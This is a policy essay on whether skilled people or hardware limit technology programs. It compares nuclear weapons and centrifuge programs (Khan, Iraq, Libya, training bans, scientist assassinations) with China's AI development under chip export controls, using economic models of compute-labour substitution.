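MacKenzie and Spinardi raise several objections to their own argument. Many of the designers they interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to stress experience that only tests could give. These designers had also worked on compact modern warheads, which leave much less room for error than a crude bomb. The first test in every other country seems to have worked, which is surprising if design depends so heavily on skills that new programs lacked. The time each program took is weak evidence of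 how hard design is, because most programs were also building an industry to produce fissile material.

The size of the staffs is better evidence. Skilled people were scarce in postwar Britain, and other parts of the government resisted releasing them, so the government is unlikely to have assigned a thousand people to a job that fifty could do from a manual.

Copying saved some work, because a proven design showed which approach would succeed. The Soviet team could safely concentrate on plutonium at first, whereas the Americans had pursued plutonium and enriched uranium at the same time.

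### Enriching uranium with a small team

Enriching uranium used to require enormous plants, but centrifuges made it possible on a small scale. A centrifuge is a fast-spinning tube that pushes the slightly heavier molecules of uranium gas toward its wall. One machine separates very little, so engineers link hundreds or thousands in a cascade.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. He concluded that nearly every state could now build a basic machine without foreign help or controlled materials. His chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014) gives the size of several teams. They were tiny compared with the weapons programs that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe:

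| Program | Task | Staff | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, from 1943 | Design the first atomic bombs | About 3,000 by 1945 | A little over two years |
| Britain, from 1947 | Copy the American plutonium bomb | More than 1,000 by 1952 | Five years |
| France, from 1955 | Design a plutonium bomb | More than 750 in 1957, three times as many by 1959 | Five years |
| United States and Britain, from 1960 | Develop a basic centrifuge | No more than 15 each | About 15 months |
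| Australia, from 1965 | Develop a centrifuge and a working cascade | Three to six | Almost six years |

The American and British centrifuge engineers started with almost no relevant knowledge and used tools like those in a college machine shop. The programs with known dates took about two years on average to develop a basic machine ready for mass production.

A centrifuge plant needs more people, but few of them have to be experts. Kemp calculates that 5,000 basic centrifuges could produce 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one implosion bomb. An assembly line with 15 to 30 workers could make 20 centrifuges a day and all 5,000 in a year. The centrifuges might cost less than $10 million in 2012 prices.

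At first, the gas centrifuge design spread through people who had worked on it. German and Austrian prisoners helped the Soviet Union perfect it by 1953, and they took that knowledge with them when Moscow sent them home in 1956. In 1957, West Germany hired two of them, American intelligence officers interviewed one, and Dutch designers learned the basics from another at a conference. The United States then paid one former prisoner, Gernot Zippe, to rebuild the centrifuge in Virginia, and it had published his reports by 1960. After that, a new program could start from the reports without hiring anyone who had worked in the Soviet Union.

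Washington soon regretted this. In 1960 it reached an understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep further centrifuge research secret (Burr, *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology*). Nine countries nevertheless had successful programs within a decade.

Kemp's figures probably make enrichment look easier than it is for a state with less industry. They cover only the development of one good machine, and the work after that takes longer. Brazil began in 1979 with ten to twenty people, but its staff grew to more than 100, and the program had cost about $250 million by 2005. Iran started in 1985 and first produced uranium suitable for power reactors in 2006.

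### A. Q. Khan and Pakistan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor in the early 1970s. In 1975 he stole centrifuge designs and supplier information and took them home to Pakistan. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said thirty years later that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan because it wanted to keep watching him.

Most accounts give Khan much of the credit for Pakistan's bomb. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes an early American study that found that even a fairly undeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, but would need foreign help to do it quickly. The Archive presents Pakistan as an example.

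Kemp thinks that Khan probably slowed Pakistan down. Pakistan already had a centrifuge program. The stolen drawings showed an advanced machine that was very hard to make, and they lacked important manufacturing specifications. Pakistan's engineers had to make so many compromises that their machine performed worse than the simple ones other countries developed alone.

Kemp relies partly on statements by the program's former head and its chief scientist. The former head was probably Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, who had reason to play down Khan's contribution because Khan displaced him in 1976. Khan's information about suppliers may also have been more useful than the drawings, since Pakistan bought many parts in Europe before governments there knew which exports to stop. But Khan does seem to have chosen the wrong machine to copy, and he later sold the same troublesome design to Iran and Libya.

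A team at the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, not Khan, did most of the work of designing Pakistan's bomb. The commission had been sending scientists abroad for training since the 1950s. American officials cited by MacKenzie and Spinardi said China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a warhead, reportedly one it had tested in 1966, but Pakistan still took several years to master implosion. Khan wrote that China also supplied 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in 1982, enough for two bombs. If that is true, Pakistan may for a while have had a proven design and the material to build it, and lacked only the skill to make it work.

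### Why programs with many scientists failed

Technology for making a bomb became easier to get after 1970, yet fewer programs succeeded. In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) counts seven states that started dedicated weapons programs before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and they took about 17 years.

Hymans, a political scientist, mostly blames management when nuclear programs struggle. Nuclear scientists work well when their superiors let them set technical goals and admit mistakes. In states with weak institutions, nothing stops a ruler from demanding quick results, changing the plan or putting a loyal relative in charge. The scientists then hide problems, promise whatever the ruler wants to hear and fight each other for favor, and they do this more when the ruler pushes them harder.

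The states that tried after 1970 were poorer on average than the early ones, and their programs faced export controls, diplomatic pressure and, in Iraq's case, an air raid, so management can't explain the whole difference. But Hymans's explanation fits Kemp's findings. If a team of fifteen could develop a centrifuge by 1961, a government that failed to do so in the 1980s with hundreds of trained engineers and plenty of money was probably using them badly. Kemp says the remaining hard part is knowing how to run a research program, and he names Libya and possibly Iraq as states that lacked that knowledge.

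### Iraq and Libya

Iraq had money, computers and a fairly large number of trained scientists, but its ruler, Saddam Hussein, jailed some of the best of them. Hussain al-Shahristani, a leading nuclear chemist, refused to work on a weapon and spent eleven years in prison. Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist, protested the arrest and was detained for about twenty months. He then agreed to lead Iraq's enrichment work.

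In 1981 Israel bombed the French-supplied reactor that might have given Iraq plutonium, so Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which was harder. In May 1987 Saddam's relative Hussein Kamel took over the project. According to a 2013 Carnegie Endowment review of Hymans's book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Kamel abruptly dropped electromagnetic enrichment in favor of centrifuges, frightened scientists with impossible deadlines, and bought equipment on the black market, where foreign governments could notice. Two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Kamel ordered a crash program to build one bomb.

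Foreign specialists helped Iraq more than they helped most other states. German engineers with years of centrifuge experience gave it sound advice, and Kemp names only one other program, South Africa's, that foreign assistance clearly sped up. Even so, by the 1991 Gulf War Iraq had produced very little enriched uranium. Iraq's crash program was going to use fuel from its French and Soviet research reactors, which international inspectors regularly checked.

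Iraq's scientists had produced at least five primitive weapon designs, each better than the one before, but they had not finished one. The planned core was so close to a chain reaction that an accident might have set it off, and one inspector suggested that a fall from a desk could be enough.

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude from inspectors' reports that Iraq's greatest weakness was a lack of skilled people. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who compared Iraq with Libya in her 2016 book *Unclear Physics*, gives more weight to the weakness of the state. In War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, she argues that both rulers weakened government institutions to keep power for themselves, which left them unable to manage a complicated technical project. Both explanations can be true of Iraq, because it had few experts in some essential fields, such as shaping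 explosions, and its leaders wasted the time of those it had.

Libya had money but few nuclear scientists, and Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled much of the ordinary state. Libya therefore tried to buy a complete program from Khan. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more, and it later ordered 10,000 of a better model. It also received documents on how to build a warhead, but Libyan officials told international inspectors that they had nobody competent to judge them. By the time Libya gave up the program in December 2003, it had run only a few small groups of centrifuges and had produced no enriched uranium.

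Iraq kept some of its nuclear specialists together after the 1991 war, while inspectors were destroying its nuclear equipment. It later said that many of the teams had stayed in place on other work, according to a history of the program posted by exportcontrols.info. Inspectors suspected that Iraq wanted the teams ready to restart the program, which would have been a form of hedging. But the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported in 2004 that Iraq's ability to rebuild the program had steadily decayed since 1991. The teams had lost their laboratories and material, so they could not practice.

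### Bans on training

In Resolution 1737, adopted in December 2006, the UN Security Council called on all states to prevent specialized teaching or training of Iranians in subjects that would help Iran enrich uranium or build nuclear missiles. The measure lapsed in 2016 under the nuclear agreement and returned in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking the agreement. Iran, Russia and China reject its return as invalid.

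The Council set stricter terms for North Korea. In March 2016, Resolution 2270 required states to prevent such training in fields including advanced physics, nuclear engineering, and computer simulation and related computer science. That November, Resolution 2321 added materials science and several kinds of advanced engineering. It also suspended most scientific cooperation with people sponsored by the North Korean government.

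By then North Korea had tested five bombs. Its scientists had been training since the 1950s at an international institute in Dubna, near Moscow. In September 2017 North Korea tested a far more powerful weapon, probably a hydrogen bomb. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California reported in 2018 that North Koreans had written about a hundred papers of possible military value with foreign co-authors, many of them in China. The ban may have made such contacts rarer, but it came too late to keep North Korea from learning to build a bomb.

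By the time of the ban on training Iranians, Iran had begun to enrich uranium and its own universities taught physics and nuclear engineering. Nobody has shown how many Iranians the ban kept out of sensitive courses or how many of them would have joined the nuclear program. About nine in ten Iranians who earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States used to stay there, so turning applicants away may have kept some specialists in Iran.

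A training ban has to be almost complete to stop a centrifuge program. If a state would otherwise have 500 suitable engineers, a ban that keeps 90 percent of them from getting the training still leaves 50, more than three times the size of the American or British team in 1960. In a state that would have had only 50, the same ban leaves five. Libya was much closer to the smaller case, and the United States barred Libyans from nuclear-related studies in 1983, long before Gaddafi bought anything from Khan. That ban may have done more good than the later UN ones, but Libya managed its program so poorly that the ban's effect is impossible to isolate.

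The Netherlands, which had lost its centrifuge secrets to Khan, applied Resolution 1737 unusually strictly. From 2008 it barred Iranian citizens, including those who were also Dutch citizens, from certain nuclear sites and specialized master's courses without an exemption. Iranians and Iranian-Dutch citizens sued, and a court in The Hague ruled in 2010 that the rule was unlawful discrimination. The Dutch Supreme Court agreed in 2012. The Security Council had told states what training to prevent but had let them choose how, and the government had not justified treating every Iranian as a risk. A government can still enforce the resolution by checking individual applicants, as Britain does.

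### The deportation of Qian Xuesen

The United States held the weapons expert Qian Xuesen for five years and then sent him back to China, a country it did not want him to help. He had come to the United States to study in 1935 and became a professor at the California Institute of Technology, where he helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. During the Second World War he worked on American missiles, and in 1945 he interviewed captured German rocket engineers for the US military.

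In June 1950 the US government took away Qian Xuesen's security clearance because it suspected him of having been a communist, which he denied. He decided to return to China, but customs officers seized his papers and immigration officers detained him for two weeks. For the next five years the government had a deportation order against him but would not let him leave, because he knew too much. It let him go in September 1955, during negotiations over Americans whom China was holding.

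The delay was meant to make Qian's secrets out of date, and it probably did. But his general understanding of rockets and his ability to organize research were more useful to China than any secret. In 1956 he became head of China's new missile research academy, where he taught young engineers, most of whom had never seen a missile. In October 1966 China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead.

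China might have done this without Qian, though probably later. The Soviet Union had provided complete missiles to copy and engineers to explain them, until it withdrew the engineers in 1960. China also had other returnees. In 1999 it gave medals to 23 scientists for their work on its bombs, missiles and first satellite, and 21 of them had studied abroad.

China built its first atomic bomb without anyone who had worked on a foreign one, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi. Soviet experts had trained thousands of its nuclear engineers and given it plans for a uranium enrichment plant, but said so little about weapons that the Chinese remembered them as "mute monks". The bomb took about nine years and several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned to look for uranium.

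### Paying former Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments feared that its unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq, Libya or North Korea. In 1992 Russian security officers stopped dozens of missile specialists who were trying to fly to North Korea. In 1996 the director of one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories killed himself, apparently in despair that he could not pay his staff.

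The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. In 1994, it began paying weapons scientists to do civilian research. A similar center opened in Ukraine, and the US Department of Energy ran its own programs. The grants reached tens of thousands of people, most of whom kept their ordinary jobs.

*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber, 2005) tested whether Western grants made scientists less willing to work for such states, using a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria. Those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, while Russian grants made no clear difference.

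This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Considering a job in North Korea is very different from moving there. Scientists who win Western grants are also likely to have better records and more foreign contacts, which give them other choices. Ball and Gerber accounted for some of these differences, but a survey can't account for all of them.

Few former Soviet weapons scientists are known to have worked for nuclear programs abroad. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where new programs found their workers if not among unemployed Soviet experts. One likely exception is Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had spent decades at a Soviet weapons laboratory and worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. International inspectors suspected he had helped Iran with explosives for a bomb. Danilenko said he had only taught Iranians to make tiny industrial diamonds using explosions.

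The programs also paid many people who posed little risk. A 2007 audit of 97 Energy Department projects by the US Government Accountability Office found that more than half of the scientists they paid had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Some institutes used the money to recruit young scientists, which could have increased the number of people with dangerous skills. Still, the payments were small compared with the harm even one experienced designer could have done by joining a program like Libya's, which had money and equipment but nobody to explain how the equipment worked.

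### Killing Iranian scientists

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four scientists and engineers whom news reports linked to Iran's nuclear work. Iran blamed Israel, which did not comment. In November 2020 a remote-controlled gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the secret weapons project that Iran halted in 2003.

Enrichment grew after both sets of killings. Iran had fewer than 9,000 centrifuges installed in early 2010 and about 19,000 by late 2013. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament ordered the government to enrich uranium to a higher level, and by April 2021 the country had reached 60 percent, close to weapons grade. This fits Hymans's argument that foreign attacks tend to unite politicians and scientists behind a program. But enrichment is a poor measure of the killings' effect, because Fakhrizadeh and at least one of the earlier victims,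 the neutron physicist Majid Shahriari, specialized in subjects that matter more for building the weapon itself.

Israel attacked this expertise openly in June 2025. Its ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, told the Associated Press that Israel had killed at least 14 nuclear scientists and that their deaths had set Iran's program back by years. The dead included Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived a bombing in 2010, and the physicist Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi. Experts replied that Iran still had its documents and younger scientists who could learn from them. Iran also had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, and after the war inspectors could not verify where it was.

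The killing of scientists continued in the war that began in February 2026. PressTV's *32-year-old Iranian scientist who was identified by DNA 10 days after martyrdom* (2026) reports the death of Mahsa Taheri, a missile scientist, in an American-Israeli attack. In October, PressTV's *National Elites Day* (2026) honored scientists and academics who had died in the two wars and mentioned their work in nuclear technology and artificial intelligence. PressTV, an Iranian state broadcaster, presents the dead as martyrs, so its reports are a poor guide to how important each was to a weapons program.

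American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a weapon designer takes five to ten years to train. If that is right, the loss of 14 senior people is serious, though how serious depends on how many others had worked closely with them, which outsiders do not know. There is also an obvious moral objection to killing scientists. Most lawyers regard weapons scientists outside the armed forces as civilians, whom the laws of war generally protect from deliberate attack.

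### When people were the limit

A lack of skilled people was the main limit in Libya, which owned centrifuges it could not run properly and warhead documents it could not evaluate. The same shortage may have delayed Pakistan for a few years in the early 1980s, if Khan told the truth about getting uranium from China. Foreign suppliers had supplied both countries with what other programs spent most of their money on, so what they still lacked was skill.

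The date of the first Soviet nuclear test depended mainly on the supply of fissile material. The first large Soviet reactor started in June 1948 and had produced enough plutonium for a bomb by the middle of 1949, and the test followed in August. More designers would not have made the test happen much earlier. Iraq also lacked fissile material in 1991, as its leaders showed when they decided to take reactor fuel. But poor organization was a large part of the reason for Iraq's shortage, because the program had spent years changing its managers and methods when a steady program might already have been enriching uranium.

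Iran does not fit neatly into any of these patterns. By 2025 it had nearly all the material it needed for a weapon and had kept its enrichment program running for decades, despite Hymans's doubts. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies said its leaders had not decided to build one. Outsiders cannot tell whether Iran also lacked the people to build one quickly.

Governments that tried to keep skilled people out of a nuclear program usually acted after the program could train its own. By then, they could delay weapon design more easily than enrichment, because a centrifuge team is small and easy to replace, while a good designer needs years of practice. The well-known cases probably understate how much a shortage of people matters, because a state that gave up early for lack of a dozen competent engineers would have left little for historians to study.

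## Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

Libya had centrifuges but lacked the people to run them. China's AI companies have nearly the opposite problem: many good researchers but too few advanced chips. Researchers can help by getting more out of each chip, avoiding failed training runs, and bringing know-how that would otherwise take months to work out.

### What a good researcher saves

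DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of saving compute. DeepSeek reported training it in 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, which Nvidia designed with slower links to other chips to meet US export rules. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $5.6 million. The figure covers only the final training, not salaries or earlier experiments. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours on a better chip to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which V3 matched or beat on most tests.

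Most of the difference comes from V3's design. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter in use for each token, or piece of a word, that it reads. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time because it sends each token through just a few specialized parts of the network. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token and needed more than eleven times as many operations.

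DeepSeek also reported that V3's training never had a jump in the loss that it couldn't recover from, and that its engineers never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. V3 trained on 2,048 chips, so each lost day would have added nearly 2 percent to the training cost.

The company continued in this direction with its next big model, V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them in use at a time, trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same formula, training it took only about three times as many operations as training V3. In a text of a million tokens, V4 needs 27 percent as much computation for each new token as DeepSeek's previous model, because it compresses its record of the earlier text. DeepSeek's engineers also wanted richer connections between the network's layers. These tended to make training unstable,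 so the engineers restricted them mathematically to keep signals from growing as they pass from layer to layer.

Know-how from elsewhere mostly saves time. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that Chinese teams are confident they can work out a method within months once someone has proved it can work (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*). A recruit who has already used the method can presumably shorten that time, because she knows which variations failed.

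The value of such a recruit is hard to measure. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used employment records from 2010 to 2022 to map how AI workers moved between companies. Companies more central in this network had slightly higher market values the next year, even after allowing for the size of their AI workforce. This fits the idea that recruits bring useful knowledge, but successful companies also attract recruits. The networks cover the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, but not China.

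Better methods also spread, so they rarely remain an advantage for long. An American researcher, Keller Jordan, published a training method called Muon in 2024 and then joined OpenAI. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told the same conference that Muon had doubled what his company's models learned from each token, and DeepSeek adopted it for V4. If every developer can get the same result with half the compute, one with ten times as many chips keeps its tenfold advantage. More efficient methods close the gap only when the developer with more chips doesn't know about them or doesn't use them.

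### What Chinese developers say they lack

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that all of China's differences from the United States in talent, models and applications come down to computing power, according to minutes of the meeting cited in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes. However, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that the company suspended its next funding round days after the remarks spread, which suggests that the minutes are probably genuine.

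According to the minutes, DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most delivered in the previous two months. It believes it is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies but has achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power.

DeepSeek's lag explains part of that twentyfold gap. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. Over 12 to 18 months, it would fall to between a third and a fifth of its starting level without any special skill at DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own efficiency would then account for the remaining factor of four to seven, if the minutes compare training compute rather than all the compute the companies own.

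Liang also said that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one even if it spent all its new funding, about $7.4 billion, on compute. One such run on V4's 33 trillion tokens would take about 134 million chip-hours, an estimate scaled up from V3's total. That would occupy all 20,000 chips for nine months but cost only about $270 million at V3's rental price. Liang must have been counting much more than a single run, such as earlier experiments and later training, or the minutes are inaccurate.

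Other developers at the January conference described a similar shortage. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that American compute was ten to a hundred times China's. Lin thought the bigger difference was in how companies used their compute, because American developers devoted a great deal of compute to next-generation research, while Alibaba needed most of its chips to meet existing commitments.

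Yao and Liang also pointed to problems other than chips. Yao said China may lack people willing to take big risks on unproven ideas. Liang said that solving China's shortage of high-quality labeled data was a matter of time, not of money or chips, according to a transcript of his meeting that the research firm Momentum Works translated from an unconfirmed recording. About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on labeling. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that compute explains all the differences. Liang was also asking investors for money to buy chips, so he had a reason to stress the chip shortage.

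### How far behind the Chinese models are

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind on reasoning tests, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a lag of about eight months across a wider set of tests.

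Some measures show the gap between Chinese and US AI almost closing. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a record-low performance gap of 6 percent in June 2026, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. But when the best models all score near the top of a test, models whose scores differ by a few percent can still differ greatly in ability.

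Harder tests show a wider gap. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, revised its main index on October 27 so that 60 percent of it uses private tests or withheld answers. On the new index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. On the previous version, the leading open-weight model was three points behind. Chinese models may have been better prepared for the public tests, or the new tests may require more scientific ability.

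The gap also varies by skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on one test of practical work in a computer terminal, but it scored 34 percent on scientific research tasks, compared with 63 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did poorly in the British and American hacking tests of July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in a web browser's software. Kimi K3 turned none of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while the strongest American models did so with 20 on average.

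### Trading people for compute

Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can replace another:

Y = [aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ]^(1/r), with r = (s − 1)/s

Here Y is research output, K is compute, L is research labor and a is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily compute and labor can replace each other. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use s percent more compute per researcher. When s is above 1, the two are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. When s is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits research output.

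Suppose a state has a tenth of its rival's compute and twice as many researchers. Set the rival's compute, labor and output to 1, and give the two inputs equal weight. If s = 2, then r = 0.5 and

Y = (0.5 × √0.1 + 0.5 × √2)² ≈ 0.75

If s = 0.5, then r = −1 and

Y = 1 / (0.5/0.1 + 0.5/2) ≈ 0.19

The same state could either double its researchers again or double its compute:

| Compute | Researchers | Output if s = 2 | Output if s = 0.5 |
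|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.34 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

With s = 2, the state could match its rival by hiring a little under three times as many researchers. With s = 0.5, its output could never exceed 0.2 however many researchers it hired, but doubling its compute would nearly double its output. The equal weights are arbitrary, and different weights would change these numbers. But for any weights, when s is below 1, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing.

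### Two estimates of s

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated s, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate of 2.58 would make compute and labor strong substitutes.

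Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, which replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. They did this because researchers often need to test an idea at nearly the size of the best current models, and those models keep growing. In this version, the estimate of s was −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If s were zero, extra researchers would be useless without more experiments.

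The two versions give different results because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of compute halves, wages stay the same, a frontier training run needs ten times as much compute, and a company buys ten times as much compute per researcher. If we measure compute, the company bought far more of something that had become cheaper, so it looks as if it replaced people with chips. But the company ran the same number of experiments per researcher as before, at five times the cost each, so counting experiments makes it look as if the company couldn't do without the experiments.

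Neither number deserves much confidence. They rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of possible experiments never changed, which they acknowledge could make that estimate badly wrong. The first version is doubtful because adding the size of the frontier models to the calculation completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

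China's models have stayed seven months behind American ones. If they had improved at only 0.19 times the American rate, they would have fallen nearly ten months further behind every year. This doesn't prove that researchers can make up for missing chips, because China also draws on American research. Its developers read American papers and can train on the answers of American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on its models' answers on a large scale. A follower can keep pace by learning from the leader even if s is low, but taking the lead would be much harder.

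Whether researchers can make up for missing chips probably also depends on the kind of work. Liang told investors that early exploratory research needs ideas and hardly any chips. Checking that an idea works in a very large model takes a great many chips, and a clever researcher can only reduce the number of tries.

Early computer weather forecasting is a useful parallel. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Charles Yang, 2025) describes a talented group at Tokyo University that began publishing on it in 1950 with hardly any computing power. Japan didn't produce regular computer forecasts until 1959, when its weather agency got an IBM machine. Almost a dozen of the group's students left for American universities in the 1950s and early 1960s. Britain's forecasters, who had to borrow a computer at weekends, made little progress between 1956 and 1959.

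Sweden did better because it built its own machine. After the US State Department signaled in 1948 that it would tightly control computer exports, a Swedish state agency built a computer that was briefly the fastest in the world. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a leading meteorologist who had returned from the United States, recruited foreign colleagues to use it. In 1954 they produced the first real-time computer forecasts. But Swedish engineers could draw on an American design, and building the machine didn't require anything like a modern chip plant.

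### Recruiting people who can make chips

China is trying to do what Sweden did, but with far more difficult hardware. Its biggest gap is in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never been allowed to ship one to China.

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype lithography machine. Two people with knowledge of the project said that former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered the company's machines. The recruits included recently retired engineers born in China, who knew a great deal and no longer answered to an employer. Recruiters offered help with buying a home and signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan, the same as Qiming typically pays. One recruit was given an identity card in a false name and then found former ASML colleagues at the laboratory who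 were also using aliases. About 100 recent graduates took apart and rebuilt parts from lithography machines, with a camera filming each desk.

The prototype could generate EUV light by early 2025 but had not made a working chip when Reuters published its report. The government wanted it to produce chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and its EUV machines were first used to make commercial chips in 2019. If China meets the 2030 date, it will have gone from prototype to chips in about five years, compared with ASML's eighteen. The recruits would deserve only part of the credit, since ASML had already shown which approach works.

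Hiring from ASML doesn't supply every skill. Even an engineer with long experience assembling ASML's machines may not know how to polish the mirrors, because the German company Zeiss makes them. Reuters found that optics was one of the main reasons the prototype lagged behind.

The evidence since then is indirect, but it doesn't suggest the prototype has eased the shortage. In January 2026 Yao still named lithography as one of the main bottlenecks. In July, the minutes of Liang's meeting described Huawei's newest AI system as comparable to Nvidia's in performance and price, but limited mainly by production capacity. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its new chips, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Liang also reportedly said DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant" chips, presumably ones that US rules bar from China, so its engineers haven't had to rely on skill alone.

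An older case shows what an experienced recruit can do with existing machines. In 2017 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, hired Liang Mong-song, who had held senior posts at TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. SMIC's most advanced chips were then 28-nanometer. It was producing 14-nanometer chips by 2019 and 7-nanometer ones by 2022, without EUV. Liang led about 2,000 engineers, so nobody can say how much of this progress was one person's work, but SMIC had been struggling to make 14-nanometer chips before the hire.

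Software engineers can also help. DeepSeek writes part of its code in TileLang, a programming language that makes it less dependent on Nvidia's software. It has also worked with Huawei to run its models on Huawei's chips, with a reported performance loss of 1 to 2 percent.

If compute and researchers are complements, an engineer who helps a factory produce more chips is worth more to China than another good AI researcher. American controls on people only partly reflect this. The rule on US persons keeps Americans out of advanced Chinese chip plants, but it does not apply to a Chinese citizen who has retired from a Dutch company.

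### When AI systems do the research

AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. In February 2026, Anthropic published a survey of 16 of its staff about its model Claude Opus 4.6. Half thought it had at least doubled their productivity, but none thought it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Opinions from 16 people are a rough measure, and much stronger models have come out since. Liang said the first purpose of DeepSeek's next model is to help the company develop the one after it. He said AI was already very useful for this, but only when working with people.

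A state that needs fewer people might seem better off, since it would have fewer to recruit and keep. But AI labor itself runs on chips. Whitfill and Wu write total research labor as

L = H + AK/c

where H is the number of human researchers, A is the quality of the algorithms, K is now the compute available for running AI researchers and c is the compute that one of them needs. A state with few chips can therefore run few AI researchers, and a state with worse algorithms gets less work out of each chip.

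Suppose the rival has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AI systems that do the work of 9,000 more. The excluded state has 2,000 researchers and a tenth of the chips, and its algorithms are half as good. Its AI systems do the work of 450 people, which brings its total to 2,450 against the rival's 10,000. Its research labor therefore goes from twice the rival's before automation to about a quarter of it. If the state still has a tenth of the rival's compute for experiments, the formula puts its output at about 0.16 of the rival's when s = 2, down from 0.75, and 0.14 when s = 0.5, down from 0.19. The loss is larger when s = 2, the case in which a large workforce would otherwise have done more to make up for missing chips.

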